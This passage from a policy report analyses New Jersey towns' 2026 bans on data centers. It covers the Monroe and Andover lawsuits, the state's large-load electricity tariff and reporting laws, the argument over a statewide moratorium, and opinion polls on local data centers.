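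The Constitution sometimes protects the materials that speakers need. In *Minneapolis Star and Tribune v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. Hexa could argue that servers are today's paper and ink. But Minnesota had singled out the press, while Monroe's ban covers servers whether they hold news articles, payroll records or cryptocurrency software. Three years later, in *Arcara v. Cloud Books*, the court let New York officials close a bookstore because of prostitution on the premises. It held that the First Amendment did not prevent the state from applying a general law to conduct unrelated to books.

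Chen's larger objection is that if the First Amendment protected anything that helps people communicate, it would also protect almost every utility, which he said "would make local government impossible". Power stations, telephone poles and paper mills all help people communicate, so a town would have to defend ordinary decisions about where to put them as if it were restricting speech.

On November 10, public interest organizations and law professors filed a friend-of-the-court brief, which lets outsiders offer arguments to a judge. Tech Justice Law (2026), the advocacy group that filed it, argues that building and operating a data center is not expressive activity, and warns that Hexa's theory would subject the zoning of warehouses and power plants to First Amendment review. Olivier Sylvain of Fordham and Laura Bingham of Temple co-wrote the brief. Its signers include the privacy organization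 EPIC, the Open Markets Institute and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

The signers are not neutral, since they include the Pinelands Alliance, which campaigned against the data center and wrote the model ordinance from which Monroe copied its definition. Their central argument is still strong, and it matches the view Chen gave in August. Tech Justice Law also says that AI output is not automatically speech, but the argument doesn't need this claim. Judge Kiel could find that a town may decide where to put a data center even if he accepts that all AI output is protected.

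Hexa's free speech claim is also hard to reconcile with its equal protection claim. Hexa argues in the first that a data center is special because it carries expression, and in the second that a data center is much like a warehouse. Lawyers may plead alternative arguments, but showing that Hexa's building resembles a warehouse makes it harder to treat the building as a medium of speech.

A narrower First Amendment argument might do better. Monroe's ban makes it a violation even to apply for approval of a data center, and applying to a public board is a form of petitioning the government, which the First Amendment protects. Hexa could reasonably argue that a town may not punish someone for submitting an application, even if it may reject the application. But if Hexa won, a judge could strike only the penalty for applying and leave the rest of the ban in place.

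### National Land Developers' case against Andover

National Land Developers, based in Media, Pennsylvania, sued Andover in Superior Court in Sussex County. It asked the court to declare Ordinance 2026-13 invalid, stop the township from enforcing it and award attorney's fees. News reports do not mention a damages claim like Hexa's. Mayor Thomas Walsh Jr. expected the litigation to cost Andover less than $20,000, according to WRNJ Radio's *Andover Township mayor updates residents on litigation, playground project and road improvements*.

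The New Jersey Supreme Court set out the main requirements for a zoning ordinance in *Riggs v. Township of Long Beach* (1988). An ordinance must serve a purpose of the Municipal Land Use Law, be substantially consistent with the master plan or meet the statute's conditions for departing from it, comply with constitutional limits, and follow the required procedure. National Land Developers says that Andover's ban had "no valid land use purpose," that it conflicted with the master plan, and that the township skipped required steps.

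The claim about purpose is difficult to win because the statute lists broad purposes, including promoting the general welfare and preventing damage to the environment. Courts also presume that an ordinance is valid, so the developer has to prove otherwise. Andover can point to noise, power demand or the character of the Route 206 area, even though Walsh publicly emphasized the conflict among residents.

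The developer has a better argument based on the master plan. Township Journal reported that the Land Use Board had worked with the committee to incorporate the Route 206 Redevelopment Plan into the master plan. The redevelopment plan eventually allowed data centers. In May 2026 the board found that banning them was also consistent with the master plan. National Land Developers calls this review "perfunctory and meritless" and says it contradicted the board's earlier actions.

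The two findings may be compatible, because a master plan sets general goals that a town can often pursue in more than one way. For example, a plan to bring businesses to Route 206 could be consistent with either allowing data centers or reserving the land for other employers. The board's position is harder to defend if the master plan now includes data centers among the intended uses. State law lets a governing body adopt an ordinance that is inconsistent with the master plan, but the body has to record its reasons. Andover's committee may not have thought it needed to record any, since the board had found the ban consistent.

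The claims about procedure may be the easiest to prove. According to WRNJ Radio, National Land Developers says that Andover failed to give required notice and that the board never prepared the report it was supposed to send the committee. Andover adopted its ban before the board's 35-day review period ended, which was lawful only if the board had already reported to the committee. Township records should show whether it had.

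But a procedural win might achieve very little, because Andover could send the ordinance back to the board, obtain a proper report and vote again. Data centers would again be a permitted use until the new ban took effect, and a complete application filed before then could claim the old rules. National Land Developers apparently had no such application ready. The township was right to say in July that filing the lawsuit gave a property owner no additional rights, since only an application can lock in earlier zoning.

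### Can National Land Developers sue at all?

In late summer, Andover's lawyers asked the court to dismiss the case on two grounds, InsiderNJ reported. They said National Land Developers had no real interest in the land because its agreement to buy the site had ended before it sued. They also said the company had never formally served the township with the complaint, and supplied a sworn statement from the municipal clerk to that effect.

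The first argument is the more serious. New Jersey lets a buyer under contract apply to develop land it does not own, so National Land Developers did not need to own the site. But without a contract, it is unclear what the company stands to lose from the ban. BHT Properties, which owns the site and plans to build a warehouse there, wrote through its lawyer that it had nothing to do with the suit. Even if the court struck down the ban, National Land Developers could not build a data center there without BHT's agreement.

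The company could argue that New Jersey courts let a wide range of parties sue, and that the ban reduces its chance of buying the land again. The argument would be stronger if BHT were willing to sell.

A federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to a data center moratorium partly because of a similar problem. The developer had been inconsistent about what kind of property interest it was claiming, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. The judge dismissed the case without prejudice, so the developer may try again. The ruling does not bind a New Jersey state court, which applies its own rules on who may sue, but it shows why National Land Developers needs to explain its connection to the airport site more clearly than just saying it is interested in developing it.

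Andover's second argument concerned formal service of the lawsuit. The township had announced in July that it knew about the suit, but a court cannot decide a case against a defendant who has not been properly served. Normally the plaintiff can fix the mistake by serving the papers or filing again. However, the 45-day deadline for filing had expired on July 12, two days after the company sued. If the court dismissed the case and National Land Developers had to start over, it would also need to persuade a judge to extend the deadline.

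The court scheduled a hearing on the township's request for October 7, 2026. It is unclear whether the hearing took place that day or how the judge ruled. A dismissal on either ground would end or delay this lawsuit without establishing that Andover's ban is lawful, so it would give other towns little assurance that similar bans are lawful.

### From draft standards to a ban

McKillop thinks Monroe and Andover both weakened their defenses by working on standards for data centers, then switching to a complete ban after protests. He thinks a town may respond to public concerns but should be able to show that it had planning reasons for its decision. His firm represents both developers and municipalities.

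Maley criticized the bans more bluntly, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer, "Nobody is giving any testimonial, any scientific reasons." He is also one of Collingswood's three commissioners, and he abstained when the borough voted on its own ban in August, calling it "a ban of reaction." But New Jersey law does not generally require scientific testimony before a council changes its zoning. Elected officials may rely on a planning board's advice, nearby towns' experience and residents' descriptions of their neighborhood.

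Public pressure alone is unlikely to make a ban invalid. In *Riggs*, the New Jersey Supreme Court wrote that judges generally should not examine legislators' motives when an ordinance is valid on its face, but may look at the ordinance's purpose when its reasonableness is not apparent. Residents' objections can also be evidence about land use. If hundreds of people say they do not want to live beside generators, a council can treat that as a reason to keep generators away from homes.

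Both sides in Monroe can use the abandoned standards. Hexa can argue that a total ban was unnecessary because the planning board had shown how to control noise, water use and emissions. Monroe can answer that the board's work documented real problems and that the council was entitled to choose a simpler and stricter solution. The council never adopted the standards, so it was not committed to them. Its cautious written reasons for the ban also help Monroe's case.

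Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, told Hayes that towns banning data centers are on firm legal ground because New Jersey gives them so much control over land use. He is right about their general power to choose permitted uses, but Hexa's argument is about an application filed before the ban took effect, and towns must still follow every required step.

Andover's change of course is harder to defend than Monroe's. Monroe's council introduced its ban four weeks after it dropped the draft standards, while Andover's committee introduced standards and then a ban within five days. That gave Andover very little time to discover that data centers, which it had spent months promoting, were unsuitable anywhere in town. Walsh also gave the developer useful evidence by saying that no amount of money was worth the divisiveness.

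He told Hayes that the case was "cut and dry" and that Andover would explain to the court "what we did and why we did it". To explain why, Andover's lawyers will want a reason that concerns the use of land, and they will be in a much better position if the committee put one in writing before it voted on May 28.

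## How the bans spread and how the state responded

By October 28, 2026, 122 of New Jersey's 564 municipalities, more than a fifth, had passed a data center ban or restriction, according to ANJEC. ANJEC updates its list monthly, and journalists were still relying on it in early December. The state government chose to regulate data centers and let towns decide where they may go.

### Who counts the bans

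CRAN supplied most of the early counts of municipal bans. Knapp (2026) reported in *Neptune Township bans data centers and ICE detention facilities* that Neptune Township became the 25th municipality with a ban on July 13, by CRAN's tally. Jersey City became the 34th on August 19 and Jackson Township the 38th on August 25, according to Insider NJ's *Jackson Becomes 38th New Jersey Town to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

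Eight days later the count had risen by 55, to 93, but councils had not passed that many bans in that time. CRAN's director, Ben Dziobek, says in *Nearly 100 NJ towns have banned data centers* (Hayes, 2026) that he did some "deep research" and found many more bans than the group had known about. Neptune was therefore probably not the 25th town to act, nor Jersey City the 34th. CRAN says it helped pass nearly 40 of the 93, about as many as were on its earlier list, so that list may have included mainly the towns where it had worked.

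ANJEC's number is larger partly because it is later and partly because it includes restrictions on particular sites. Its table also lists Hammonton, where existing zoning keeps data centers out, though it is unclear whether Hammonton is one of the 122. In December, Hayes (2026) linked to ANJEC's list in *NJ mayor called data center bans 'irresponsible.'* and wrote that more than 120 towns had banned data centers. That slightly overstates the total, because some of the measures are narrower than a ban.

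The measures vary in scope. Jersey City removed data centers and "cyber hotels" from the permitted uses in its industrial zones, according to 6sqft's *Jersey City bans data centers on industrial land* (2026). Five data centers inside existing office buildings may stay. Neighboring Bayonne removed data centers from every zoning category, and Monroe expressly prohibited them throughout the township. Jersey City's measure may block nearly as much as a citywide ban would, because its industrial land was where a standalone data center could have been built. But an owner could more easily avoid Jersey City's measure than Monroe's by classifying a computer hall as another use.

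The count is also a poor measure of how much construction the bans prevented. Asbury Park counts the same as Monroe, but its mayor, Tom Moor, told Hayes that opposing data centers was "easy" because a city of 1.4 square miles had nowhere to put one.

The bans cluster geographically. In ANJEC's table, 11 of the 24 municipalities in Gloucester County, where Monroe is, had passed a measure, compared with only 4 of 70 in Bergen County, in the more built-up north. Towns near Monroe may have been following their neighbors, but they also had more open land to worry about and a noisy data center nearby in Vineland.

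### What later towns took from the first cases

Dziobek described the spread as "a feedback loop" in which a town passes a ban and a neighbor takes "the exact ordinance". Hayes reported that CRAN and the Pinelands Alliance had drafted wording and shared it with dozens of local lawmakers. In September, Middletown introduced a ban covering every zoning district soon after neighboring Holmdel adopted its own restrictions, according to Public Record NJ's *Middletown Township Introduces Ordinance to Ban Data Centers* (2026).

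It is harder to tell whether other towns copied Monroe, Millville or Andover directly. Monroe took its definition from the Alliance's model, so a later ordinance that resembles Monroe's may have the same source. Cherry Hill and Monroe both exempted businesses' small server rooms, which the model did not, but any town could have seen the need for that exemption. It is unclear whether another council adopted Monroe's more unusual provisions, such as the penalty for applying.

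CRAN worked with officials on the ordinances in Neptune and Jersey City. Bayonne's campaign began before all three spring bans. Residents started demanding a ban in December 2025 during a fight over a proposed data center, according to *Bayonne says no to new data centers* (Brodner, 2026). Sharon Ashe-Nadrowski made the issue part of her campaign for mayor and won in May along with her entire council slate. The new council passed the ban unanimously in August.

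Other towns banned data centers before any developer had formally applied to build one. Medford's council did so unanimously in June. Some residents at the hearing asked whether the township was deciding too early, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Medford bans data centers within town limits amid public debate about AI*. Mayor Michael Czyzyk answered that the council could later amend the ordinance to allow data centers in the redevelopment district, and that he would consider a project that brought in money without harming residents.

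Cherry Hill passed its ban in July, also unanimously and with no developer involved. Mayor David Fleisher told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the township should not be "a guinea pig" for a changing technology. He said he was not worried about a lawsuit because Cherry Hill's professionals had put their information on the record before the vote. This process was more careful than Andover's, which was hurried.

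Mount Laurel, which borders Cherry Hill, has refused to join them. At a council meeting in November, Mayor Stephen Steglik called other towns' bans "theater" and said one in Mount Laurel would be "irresponsible" because it would invite a lawsuit, Hayes reported. These criticisms don't fit together well, because if a ban is only theater because nobody wants to build, nobody has much reason to sue over it. Steglik also wrote that municipalities "technically cannot ban specific types of industry", but that is too broad, since New Jersey towns use zoning to choose which uses to permit.

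Hayes found that Steglik and his running mate had received $6,500 from Pennoni Associates, an engineering firm that works on data centers in other states. Steglik said the contributions were lawful and that Pennoni had not approached the township about a data center. The firm has also donated to several other Democrats, including $1,000 to Governor Mikie Sherrill's 2025 campaign, so the contributions alone do not explain his position.

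Dziobek replied to Steglik that developers had sued only where a town passed its ban after a project had been proposed. The known cases support him. Besides Monroe and Andover, Montgomery Township in Somerset County faces a $300 million suit from E. Kahn Development, which had an application pending when the township banned data centers. Beth McManus, a land-use planner, said that an ordinance does not automatically expose a town to litigation, but that a town that skips the analysis of why data centers are unsuitable could be sued and lose.

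### The governor's four-part plan

Sherrill announced her plan on May 27, eight days after Millville's vote and one day before Andover's. It had four parts, according to the New Jersey Governor's Office: making data centers pay for their effect on the grid, requiring reports on energy and water use, helping towns negotiate community benefits agreements, and securing well-paid union construction jobs. The governor's announcement contains no siting standards, although McKillop lists them as the fourth part. New Jersey therefore has no statewide rule on how far a data center must be from a home. Towns that want their own rule can adapt the New Jersey Sierra Club's model siting ordinance, which ANJEC has posted beside the model bans.

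The most substantial part of the plan is a large-load tariff, a separate set of electricity rates and conditions for very large customers. Brian Lipman, who directs the state office that represents ratepayers, gave lawmakers the example of a data center that needs $100 million in new wires, substations and other upgrades. All customers would share that cost under ordinary rates, but the bill would make the data center pay it, according to WHYY's *N.J. General Assembly passes bill requiring large data centers to pay*.

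Former governor Phil Murphy had let a similar bill die at the end of his term, Utility Dive reported. Sherrill signed the new one, the New Jersey Legislature's *Assembly, No. 796* (2026), on July 7. It directs the Board of Public Utilities, the state's utility regulator, to set the minimum size at which a data center is subject to the tariff. That threshold cannot exceed 50 megawatts, and the board must count neighboring buildings under common ownership as one so that a developer cannot avoid the tariff by splitting up a campus.

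A large data center will have to guarantee payment for at least 85 percent of the electricity supply it requests, normally for ten years. If it requests 100 megawatts and uses only 40, it still has to pay for 85. This protects other customers if a utility builds for a project that shrinks or closes. The developer must also disclose similar requests it has made to other utilities, which should reduce double counting in demand forecasts. In an emergency, utilities must cut power to large data centers before they cut it to homes, with an exception for critical equipment.

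The act is weaker on clean energy than the governor's office described. In August the New Jersey Governor's Office said the legislation "requires data centers to bring their own clean energy". The act requires the board only to "incentivize" this, for example by connecting data centers sooner if they commit to it. Data centers are exempt from the 85 percent guarantee for any electric service that a utility approved before the act, but most of the other conditions apply to them.

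The tariff also cannot do much about the higher prices that customers pay when demand grows across PJM, because the act expressly leaves wholesale electricity to federal regulators. NJBIA, the state's largest business association, opposed the tariff. Its president, Michele Siekerka, argued in NJBIA's *Sherrill signs legislation tackling energy costs, data center power demand* that a tariff on an emerging industry was the wrong answer, and doubted that data centers were the main cause of rising rates. Her doubt is hard to reconcile with the market monitor's estimates, at least for the 2025 increase. Even if she were right about the region as a whole, it would still be reasonable to charge a data center for a substation that a utility builds only for it.

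### Where the legislation stands

The tariff was law in December 2026, but no data center was paying it yet. The board has until July 2027 to issue standards, and utilities then have 180 days to propose their rates. If the board and the utilities use the full time, the proposals will arrive in early January 2028, and the board will still have to approve them.

The reporting requirement became law on August 27. Data center operators must tell the board twice a year how much energy they use, how much of it goes to cooling, where their water comes from and how much water they use on the busiest day. Residents of Monroe and Millville did not have these figures when they argued over water. Sherrill also signed a law in August ending a tax credit program for AI companies. Kahn (2026), in *Sherrill*, put the program at $500 million, while Hayes wrote that the governor had canceled $250 million in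 credits.

The state has issued guidance on community benefits agreements but does not require them. These are binding contracts in which a developer promises a town things such as road repairs, school funding or limits on noise. NJEDA's *Comprehensive Plan on Data Centers* (2026), a website run by the state's economic development agency, offers towns a template and help checking a developer's claims about power, water and taxes. It also presents El Paso, Texas, as a cautionary example. El Paso gave Meta an 80 percent property tax reduction for 35 years, and in 2026 its council rejected an attempt to end the agreement despite sustained opposition.

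A ban gives a town leverage, because a developer who needs the council to repeal it has a strong reason to offer good terms. If the zoning already permits a project, the developer can apply without offering anything. Andover had given up some of that leverage by allowing data centers before negotiating any payment.

Two other bills would go further. In October the Senate passed S-4304, which would bar nondisclosure agreements that keep data center plans from the public, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Senate passes bill to ban secrecy agreements in data center approvals* (2026). A5482, introduced in the Assembly in September, would impose a six-month moratorium on data centers over 10 megawatts. It is unclear whether either bill has advanced since.

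None of the measures Sherrill has signed overrides a local ban. The tariff act deals with electric service and does not mention zoning, and a temporary state halt would leave the bans in place. Lawmakers have announced more than a dozen data center bills this session, so another bill could still address local bans. But the governor has supported local choice, telling Kahn, "Towns can make their own decision." McKillop sees a growing gap between the state, which expects data centers in its policy, and the towns that exclude them. For now the conflict is more political than legal, because the state has not required any town to accept a data center.

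### The argument over a statewide moratorium

In May, more than 60 environmental, labor and community groups asked Sherrill to use emergency powers to halt new data centers until the state had regulations in place. Their proposal covered facilities of 20 megawatts or more, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. A separate petition calls for a three-year halt.

The best argument for a state moratorium is that towns cannot solve a regional problem separately. Daniel Croson, who introduced Warren Township's ban, said when it passed in June that "no single town can solve these issues alone" and called for a state moratorium (Pena, 2026, *Warren Township Committee votes to ban data centers*). Jersey City council members also said that local governments should not have to fight projects one at a time. A moratorium would also spare small towns the cost of defending their ordinances in court.

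Sherrill's spokesman, Darwin Pham, answered that she had acted "instead of doing a three-year study". The governor thinks data centers suit some towns and not others, and several local officials who passed bans agree. Jackson's ordinance came from Chris Pollak, a Republican councilman who said that nobody was looking to build there and that more than half the township was Pinelands or wetlands. He opposed a statewide moratorium because another community might want a data center.

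Abe Silverman, an energy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, raised a more technical objection. He told Hayes that most of the effect on New Jersey's electricity prices comes from outside the state, which shares its grid with the other PJM states. New York, whose governor ordered a one-year halt in July on new data centers of 50 megawatts or more, has its own regional grid. Silverman's point is a strong argument against expecting a moratorium to lower bills, but it does not address complaints about noise, water or generators. A state halt could prevent those problems as well as a local one could.

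A moratorium would also have to last long enough to be useful. If the six-month halt in A5482 began in January 2027, it would end in July, about when the utility board's standards are due and before utilities had to propose their rates. A one-year halt would come closer to being long enough, but New York's experience suggests that even a year may not be enough. In December, lawmakers there were sending their governor a bill with stricter permanent rules, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

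### What the polls found

Stockton University polled 642 registered New Jersey voters from April 21 to 27, the week Monroe passed its ban. Interviewers told respondents that some towns had proposed bans, then asked, "Would you support or oppose such a ban in the town where you live?" Fifty-six percent said they would support one, 22 percent would oppose it and 21 percent were not sure, according to the university's *AI and Data Centers* (2026). The margin of error was 3.9 percentage points. Support was 64 percent among Democrats, 54 among independents and 46 among Republicans.

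When the same voters had to choose an approach for the whole state, 46 percent preferred to encourage data centers under strict regulation, 12 percent to encourage them with fewer rules, and 35 percent to discourage them altogether. Many people apparently wanted regulated data centers in New Jersey but none in their own town. Forty-four percent had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about the growth of AI data centers in the state. Only 35 respondents lived in the region the poll labeled South, too few to say much about opinion around Millville.

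Stockton polled voters again in October and found that 65 percent opposed building data centers in their own communities, while voters were evenly divided about building them elsewhere, according to New Jersey Globe (2026). The increase from 56 to 65 percent does not prove that opposition grew, because opposing a local data center is different from supporting a law against all of them. In a Rutgers-Eagleton Poll (2026) the same month, most residents did not want a data center in their area or anywhere in the state, a result less favorable to the governor's position.

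In an April Fairleigh Dickinson University poll, 65 percent of voters supported a temporary halt to data center construction until more power plants joined the grid, and 32 percent opposed it (Blackburn, 2026, *N.J. voters want moratorium on data center construction, growth in energy supply*). Advocates of a moratorium often cite this poll, but it offers less support for a three-year halt to study pollution and water.

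National polls disagree more about having a data center nearby. Gallup's result is from *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026). Milltown's is from Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) and Public First's is from Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans’ least favored development, poll finds* (2026).

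| Poll | Published or taken | Would support one nearby | Would oppose one nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2026 | 27% | 71% |
| Milltown | June 2026 | 38% | 34% |
| ITIF and Public First | September 2026 | 26% | 46% |

Almost everyone in Gallup's poll took a side, while 28 percent of respondents in each of the other two polls did not. Gallup may therefore have counted many people with weak opinions as opponents. That does not explain why only Milltown's poll found more support than opposition. In that poll, only 8 percent of opponents knew of a data center near their home, so most opposed data centers without having lived near one.

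When ITIF and Public First asked about ten kinds of nearby development, data centers had the least support, behind even a power plant or electrical infrastructure at 35 percent. Nearly half of respondents would rather leave nearby land undeveloped, even if a data center were its only viable use. In Monroe and Andover, however, the alternative to a data center was a warehouse, not undeveloped land.

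The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* reports a survey that makes a closer comparison, and that may be the Harvard survey Zaffarese cited as showing a preference for warehouses. In November 2025, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans about a data center, a large e-commerce warehouse, an automobile factory and a petrochemical plant. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed the survey, concluded that people judge data centers much as they judge other big industrial projects. Expectations about local quality of life mattered more than electricity prices. If that holds in New Jersey, lower bills under Sherrill's tariff may do little to reduce opposition.

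### Do bans push data centers into weaker towns?

There is little evidence so far that the bans have sent data centers to neighboring towns with less money for lawyers or a greater need for tax revenue. After Monroe's ban, Hexa sued over the same land instead of taking its project to another town, and the developers in Andover and Montgomery also sued over their land. Many other towns that passed bans had no project to displace. Still, a ban could plausibly push a project into a neighboring town, which is one reason to prefer a state policy.

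The bans have also reached beyond well-off suburbs. East Orange, one of the state's poorer cities, has passed one, and ANJEC lists Newark among six municipalities that have passed or proposed moratoriums. Poorer towns can copy a model ordinance at little cost, but they would find it much harder to defend one against a $300 million lawsuit.

Mount Laurel is an early test of whether bans push data centers into neighboring towns, because it has no ban and borders a town that passed one in July. By early December it had received no data center application. Five months is too short to tell, since developers can take years to choose a site and also need power lines and enough land. Developers may be more likely to move to another state than to the next town. Pennsylvania and Virginia already have far more data centers than New Jersey, and a statewide moratorium would give developers another reason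 to go there.

The tariff act could eventually provide better evidence. It will require developers to disclose any similar requests they have pending with other utilities, in New Jersey or elsewhere, so regulators should be able to see when a project refused in one place reappears in another. The public may see less, because the act protects commercially sensitive information.
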